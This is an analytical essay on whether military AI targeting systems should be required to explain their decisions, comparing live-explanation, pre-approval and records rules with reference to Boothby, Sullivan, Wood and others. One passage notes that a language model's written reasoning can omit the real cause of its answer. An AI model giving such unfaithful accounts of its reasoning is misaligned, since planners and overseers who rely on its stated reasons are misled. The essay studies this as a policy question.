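Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had taken several steps, including requiring all systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. An explainability requirement could mean different things depending on who must receive an explanation and when.

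A live-explanation rule would require a system to explain every decision to its user in time for the user to act. The operator would learn why the flour lorry scored 0.91 before she accepted the label.

Under a pre-approval rule, developers would have to explain the main basis for a model's decisions to testers and legal reviewers before an army could field it. The drone's developers would have had to show what the network mostly relied on when it labeled a vehicle military, and someone might then have noticed the cranes.

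A records rule would require the army to keep the records investigators would need to explain a failure later, such as the picture of the lorry, the version of the network and the training data. It would not require anyone to be able to explain the network's decisions when the drone entered service.

The live-explanation rule is the strictest, but an army could obey it and still break the records rule by showing the operator a heatmap and then deleting it. The live-explanation rule would also prohibit some weapons that are not opaque. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. No user could then receive an explanation, so the rule would prohibit even a simple munition that homes in on radars. Exempting weapons without a user would be worse, because an army could then comply by removing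 the operator.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, sets out ten questions about opaque systems in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). One of them contains an argument for requiring explanations:

1. A system can pass its tests by giving right answers for wrong reasons.
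2. Elsewhere, the same reasons can lead it to disastrously wrong answers.
3. If nobody knows how the system gets from inputs to outputs, test results cannot rule this out.

Good test results might therefore not justify using the system. Boothby leaves this as a question and does not conclude that all opaque systems are unlawful.

The evidence for the first premise is good, since networks trained on the MSTAR radar images depended heavily on the ground around the vehicles. A wrong reason can do harm even inside the operating envelope, although someone might object to the second premise by denying this. A network that detects mud will label military vehicles correctly if they are the only muddy vehicles on the approved road. But one wet week would cover the civilian lorries in mud too, and nobody would think to limit the envelope to dry weather without knowing that the network relied on mud.

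One objection to the third premise is that testers can run more demanding tests. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 candidate networks rely on mud and that all 1,000 pass the ordinary test. Because every network passes, the chance that a given one relies on mud is still 10 per cent. The testers then swap the ground in the pictures, which exposes 90 of the 100 networks that rely on mud and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 that don't. Of the 865 that pass, ten rely on mud, or about 1.2 per cent.

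This reply works for mud because the testers suspected it. Swapping the ground is both a test and a kind of explanation, because it shows whether mud affected the label. A pre-approval rule could require developers to run many such checks and report the results, but it could not sensibly require proof that no shortcut remains, since current explanation methods do not reliably reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects.

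Explanations may also fail when the network does. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, observe that the explainability of object detectors depends on the model's design, its training data and where people use it, and often gets worse when the data change. A heatmap method that reviewers approved on clear pictures could mislead in smoke. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who both work in the Dutch defence establishment, still want armies to look inside these systems. Where a company insists on secrecy, they suggest contracts that keep the system closed to the market but let trusted government staff audit it.

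Boothby's argument gives less support to the other two rules. An operator with 20 seconds would struggle to discover that a network relies on mud, and records would help the army discover it only after a mistake.

Armies may connect several AI systems, and Boothby asks whether people could then explain the combined output, even if they could explain each system. A pre-approval rule that applied only to single products would miss the failure in the earlier example, where a new classifier gave higher scores than the ranking program was designed for and the number of civilian vehicles on the target list doubled.

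### Can an unexplained attack be discriminate?

Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Boothby asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. The argument that it cannot is that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, so someone has to judge beforehand whether an attack will meet both requirements. On this view, nobody can make that judgement about a process that nobody can explain.

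The last step treats explaining and predicting as the same thing. Boothby restates the question as one about an attack whose outcome people cannot predict and whose compliance they cannot determine with acceptable reliability. Testers may be able to determine how often the drone mislabels civilian lorries, and under what conditions, without explaining any of its labels. A soldier who mislabels more lorries than the drone is not better at distinguishing civilian from military targets just because he can give his reasons.

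Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, accepts part of this objection in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He thinks AI is most promising for telling military targets from civilians, a task it may generally do more accurately than people. But he points out that some legal questions are much harder than recognising a tank. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an American naval handbook tells combatants to make an "honest determination" of whether a civilian is doing so, based on all the relevant facts available. Sullivan doubts that a commander can make that determination without knowing what the software's output is based on.

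Proportionality is even harder, because the commander has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which changes as the war proceeds. Sullivan cites Germany's position that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract.

Proportionality judgements are also hard to test. Testers can photograph 3,000 lorries and check what each one was, but they cannot collect 3,000 attacks with agreed answers about whether the civilian harm was excessive. If software made these judgements, a high test score would show only that it agreed with whoever had labelled the examples. An army would therefore have to leave the judgement to a person or show the commander how the software had weighed each attack. For this one task, the argument supports a live-explanation rule.

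Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, hoped that explanations would help much earlier, during simulated trials. People could see which cues a weapon had recognised, which it had prioritised and how it had handled something new. The explanations would not improve the weapon's ability to distinguish, but people would learn the limits of that ability. This is an argument for the pre-approval rule.

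She also suggested programming a weapon to attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria. But in the case of the flour lorry, an explanation such as "part of a missile launcher behind the cab" would meet any reasonable criterion and still be false.

Kwik and Van Engers argue that military incentives push AI towards complex tasks in changing, unstructured surroundings, and that these tasks require more opaque models. The problem may therefore grow as armies give AI harder work, and explanations may be hardest to produce for the systems whose legal judgements most need them.

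### Precautions against errors nobody understands

Attackers must take feasible precautions, including verifying that a target is military. Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information the software based its recommendation on and how it weighed that information. Nathan Wood opposes making explainability a general requirement, but he and Rebera make a similar point in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026). They write that commanders cannot set sensible limits on a system without some understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how severe those mistakes could be, so anyone who lacks that understanding should not deploy it.

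Knowing what mistakes a system makes is different from knowing why it makes them. The drone's commander can avoid building sites once he knows about the cranes, even if nobody can explain the fault. Some precautions work even if nobody knows about the fault. In Minab, someone who looked at recent satellite pictures could have seen signs of a school without knowing anything about Maven.

Independent checks take time, however, and many armies buy AI to save time. According to Sullivan, Israeli officials credited a system called the Gospel with raising the number of targets they could identify in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. If an analyst needed 30 minutes to check each target from scratch, checking 100 targets a day would take 50 hours of work, or seven analysts on eight-hour shifts. If the software listed its sources and their dates, and this cut each check to ten minutes, three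 analysts could do it. An explanation can make checking faster, though a commander might also use it as an excuse for not checking.

Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot choose a fast method of attack and then use the lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. If that is right, an army without seven analysts should approve fewer targets. The live-explanation rule would then be one way to meet the duty to verify targets, and hiring analysts would be another.

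### Responsibility and learning from mistakes

Boothby also considers human error, which he suggests others can identify, understand, forgive and learn from. When an AI system fails, they may not discover what went wrong in time, or at all, which delays the lessons and makes it harder to decide who was responsible.

The Uber investigation is a partial answer, because investigators assigned responsibility without explaining the classifier. An army could also learn a lot without new explanation methods, because Human Rights Watch's list of the causes of opacity includes secrecy, missing documents, lack of training and unclear information about the data, as well as technical opacity. A heatmap would not help with any of these non-technical causes, but better records and contracts would help with several.

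The records rule thus has good support. Kwik adds that many problems of military AI become visible only after a failure has harmed people. The rule's main weakness is that the records become useful only after such harm. Human Rights Watch objects to improving systems by using them on real people instead of establishing beforehand how they behave.

Salmanowitz also gives a reason to want explanations before deployment. If a commander reviewed a weapon's explanations in simulated missions and then decided which tasks to delegate to it, others could hold the commander responsible for that decision. Boothby, however, writes that commanders may normally assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful within the stated limits. That puts much of the responsibility on the reviewers and the officials who wrote those limits, so they need the explanation more than the operator does.

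### Wood's case against the requirement

In his 2024 article, Wood begins with weapons that contain little or no AI. A ship's close-in gun, for example, relies mainly on the speed and heading of an approaching object. Its crew needs to know when the gun will work and when it won't, and they can learn this in training without becoming engineers.

Wood thinks opacity does little harm in some other systems. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme developed software for dogfights, and in one competition AI pilots reliably outperformed people in several areas. Nobody may be able to explain why the software made a particular turn, but Wood expects few targeting mistakes in a close fight between jets. This seems reasonable if someone has already identified the other aircraft. The Tornado and the two F/A-18s that American forces shot down show that the danger often lies in identification.

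Wood argues that explanations have no value during the mission for weapons that operate without supervision, because nobody is there to read them. He adds that an explanation given in advance would be too long to use if it listed everything that might influence the weapon, including every angle, temperature and kind of light. A shorter list might leave out the combination that causes the next mistake.

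When a weapon is supervised, someone can read its explanations, but Wood sees risks in both short and full ones. A short explanation may omit the factor that misled the system, while a full one may require a computer scientist's training to understand. An army might also think that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, or that an operator trained on one system can switch to another. It might then neglect the close familiarity with a system that Wood considers most important, and treat explainability as a "check box" that permits deployment.

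Wood compares an opaque weapon to a combat dog. A handler can't read a dog's mind, but after long training together he usually knows when it will behave and when it might not. Wood distinguishes six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, including sniffing for food that might be there and sniffing for food that definitely is. He could describe them all to a stranger, but the stranger would not know what "faster than usual" looked like for that dog. Wood thinks an animal psychologist with a better theory of dogs would predict a particular dog less well than its handler. He therefore wants dedicated handlers who train with individual systems or small groups of them.

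The comparison is useful for explaining why an operator might trust something opaque, but drones differ from dogs in several ways:

- A handler sees what his dog does, while an operator may never learn whether the lorry was carrying flour.
- A dog stays the same dog, whereas a supplier may replace the drone's network every two weeks.
- Familiarity teaches people about common behaviour. If a drone sees 500 vehicles a day and misreads a feature found on one in 50,000, its operator will see that mistake about once every hundred days.
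- A thousand drones would need a great many dedicated handlers.

Wood has since qualified his view. In a footnote to *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), he allows that trust based on familiarity may not lead directly to good predictions, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. He and Rebera also write that, other things being equal, people should not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves outcomes, streamlines a process or reduces the inputs needed.

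Their main example is a commander whose enemy is mobilising large forces but has not yet attacked. She can cope for now. But if the enemy added another type of threat, opened another front or began sabotage behind her lines, she would run short of what they call judgement, a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. She might then let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles so that she could think about everything else. This example is persuasive, but the phrase "streamlines a process" is so broad that it would cover nearly anything an army wants to buy.

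The 2024 article also assumes that armies act in good faith, review their weapons properly and program them to avoid false positives. A legal requirement matters most for armies that might not do these things.

Wood's case is strong against the live-explanation rule but weak against the others. He says explanations help engineers design a system and find out why it misbehaved, which is what the pre-approval and records rules are for. His warning about a check box still applies to the pre-approval rule if reviewers accept any explanation that looks tidy.

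He also cites the Vincennes shootdown, quoting an account that blames a poor interface and overconfidence in the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of a crew that rejected a correct identification. The two accounts differ on whether the crew trusted the machine too much or too little, but explaining its inner workings would not have been the obvious remedy in either case.

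### People are opaque too

Armies don't require soldiers to explain how their brains work before deploying them. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) collects evidence that people often don't know the real reasons for their own decisions.

In one experiment she describes, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They said that they liked the box or that their mothers used it, and none mentioned the word pair. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had not chosen. They noticed only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

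Kovite applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American nuclear missiles was false. He gave good reasons, including that five missiles made little sense as a first strike. He also said he had "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite suspects the feeling influenced his decision more than the reasons did. She also describes American soldiers in Afghanistan in 2011 who called in an air attack on what they thought were men building a fighting position. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers had come under attack there every day for a week, which may have affected what they saw.

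These cases weaken Boothby's contrast between human and machine errors, since a soldier's explanation after a mistake may be sincere but false. They also weaken the case for the live-explanation rule. If armies allow soldiers to use force without a reliable account of their reasoning, supporters of the rule need to say why a machine should meet a higher standard.

One answer is that people have long experience of how other people fail. Officers know that tired or frightened soldiers misjudge threats, and they can rotate them or give them more time. Stadelmann and colleagues describe machine errors as different in kind, because they can look senseless to people even when they follow from the training data. Officers don't have the same lifelong experience with a neural network that treats dust differently from smoke. Every copy of that network can also make the same mistake, whereas soldiers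 differ from one another.

Kovite hopes that explainable AI will be easier to correct than people, so she is not arguing against explanations. In the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, a member of the aircraft's crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to use such circular reasoning. Her article predates the language models that now help rank targets. Their written reasoning can also leave out the real cause of an answer, much as the students left out the ocean and the moon.

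Investigators could spot the circular reasoning at Kunduz because they knew what the people involved had said to each other, without relying on anyone's introspection. The comparison with people therefore does not weaken the case for the records rule.

### Tested medicines with unknown mechanisms

Some bioethicists argue that careful testing can be enough even when nobody can explain why something works. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before researchers understood its mechanism. Doctors have also used lithium for decades to stabilise mood without being sure how it works.

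Plausible explanations have also led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much of the breast as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people were getting more cancer and dying more often than those who took neither. Patients would have been worse off if a good explanation had been enough for a treatment to be approved.

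The argument against requiring explainability in weapons is strongest when a readable model is less accurate than an opaque one. Suppose a readable network mislabels 3 per cent of civilian vehicles and an opaque one mislabels 1 per cent. Over 10,000 civilian vehicles, the readable network would make 200 more mistakes. The people in those vehicles would have good reason to prefer the opaque network, provided that its error rate is the same in use as in testing.

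That condition is easier to meet in medicine. Doctors can compare a drug with existing treatment in randomised trials and follow patients to see who recovers. Armies often lack comparable data about the civilians they harm. An enemy can also study a military system to find ways to defeat it, while a patient's body doesn't do this with a drug. Bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics, however, which is a reason to keep testing them. The argument from medicine is also stricter than it sounds, because its defenders want institutions to limit a system to the exact task they have tested, compare it with current practice and keep checking it in use.

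Medical writers disagree about whether AI must be explainable. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand a system, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. The user experiments described earlier are a reason to test that claim separately for soldiers.

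The medical argument therefore counts against a pre-approval rule that bars every unexplained model, however accurate, but it is compatible with looking for explanations. It also depends on records, because testing aspirin required keeping track of the patients.

### The cost of waiting

An army that delays deployment until it can explain a system's behavior may face an enemy that deploys without an explanation. If a drone would destroy launchers that are firing at a city, more civilians also die with each month of delay. Boothby expects states whose survival is at stake to pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage, even if some interpretations of the law might prohibit it.

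The delay depends largely on the rule. Keeping records mostly requires storage, planning and a cooperative supplier. A pre-approval rule might add weeks if it required a defined search for shortcuts. If it required a complete explanation of the network, it could delay the drone indefinitely, because no current method can provide one. A live-explanation rule would slow every decision for as long as the army used the system.

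Lindelauf and Meerveld advise defence organisations not to let fear of falling behind other states rush them. They note that the executives who predict wars fought with drone swarms often sell the systems those wars would require. They also argue that irresponsible use will be militarily unsound. They offer no measurements to support this, but it is plausible, since a drone that mislabels 40 per cent of vehicles in smoke would give an army much less of an advantage than advertised.

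The argument from urgency could justify skipping tests as easily as skipping explanations. Its supporters might reply that testing has proved useful and explanations have not, which is a fair objection to the live-explanation rule. The urgency argument is also stronger for a country under attack than for one that chooses when to start a campaign.

### Boothby's thresholds

Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests that they set a threshold for each use of AI. Testers would measure a system against the threshold, and the legal reviewer would use the result. He thinks a system that decides whether a state goes to war or uses a nuclear weapon might need to score ten on a scale from zero to ten, and that most uses of force would need a high or very high score.

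It makes sense for the standard to rise with the stakes. But a single number can hide the most important difference between two systems. Suppose testers show two networks 100 military and 900 civilian vehicles:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles labelled correctly | 95 | 80 |
| Civilian vehicles mislabelled | 18 | About 2 |
| Correct labels out of 1,000 | 977 | About 978 |

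The overall scores are nearly equal, but A endangers about nine times as many civilians. Wood makes a similar objection to any single scale of trustworthiness. A system that holds back near civilians may be less reliable at striking targets and still be morally better. A peacekeeping force might distrust a lethal drone that an army would trust in a war against another army. States could meet this objection by setting separate thresholds for missed targets and for harm to civilians.

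High thresholds are also hard to verify. Ten of the drones produce 150,000 labels a month. If nearly all the vehicles are civilian and the army will tolerate only one wrong label a month, it needs an error rate of about one in 150,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 450,000 independent trials without an error to show this. As the stakes rise, tests alone are less able to show that a system meets the threshold, so the army has to rely more on simple guards, human checks or good reasons to expect the network to work. No test can establish a score of ten, which Boothby equates with absolute confidence. Requiring that score for nuclear decisions would amount to a ban, which states could adopt explicitly instead.

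Boothby also says that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system fail, from bias and hacking to an operator's misunderstood instruction, and test for all of them. But nobody can write a complete list for a neural network that analyzes images. Testers can report the factors they tested for, and a state could set its threshold higher when that list is short.

### Three systems, three rules

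The same rule has very different effects on a ship's missile defence, a drone that attacks vehicles by itself and software that recommends targets.

| System | Live explanation | Explanation before approval | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence with written rules | Too slow to help during an attack | Available, because reviewers can read the rules | Easy to keep on the ship |
| Vehicle-hunting drone | Impossible without a link to a user | Partial, with current methods | Possible, but the weapon may destroy them |
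| Target-recommendation tool | Feasible for sources and dates | Partial, especially if it includes a language model | Easy to keep on servers |

A missile flying at 300 metres a second that first appears 15 kilometres away reaches the ship in 50 seconds. If the crew had to read an explanation for each interception, the ship could be lost while they read. Explaining the system before approval would take almost no extra work, because engineers wrote its rules. But rules can be readable and still be bad. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were far too broad, and to discover that, reviewers would have had to ask which friendly aircraft also met them. If the navy later replaced the rules with a neural network, it would have much more to explain before approval, though the inputs would still be quantities people understand, such as speed and height.

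For the drone, the pre-approval rule matters most and is hardest to satisfy. Reviewers could require tests on edited pictures, a search for shortcuts and a list of known weaknesses, and approve the drone only for a narrow set of conditions. Requiring a full account of how the network works would in effect ban the drone. A munition that destroys its own memory when it strikes could send its last picture first. At 150,528 bytes, the picture would take about 1.2 seconds to send over a link that carries a million bits a second. Jamming might block the transmission, so the army would also need to keep a copy of the network and its test record at home.

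A target-recommendation tool usually has people available to read its explanations, and in a planned campaign they have hours or days to do so. The most useful explanation may be simple. At Minab, a line giving the source of the site's classification and the date it was last checked could have prompted someone to look at a newer image. That line would not have explained how the software weighed its evidence, so a planner would still need test results or a model that people can read to judge the ranking. If a language model writes the reasons, the screen should link to the original records so that the planner can check the site without relying on the model's account.
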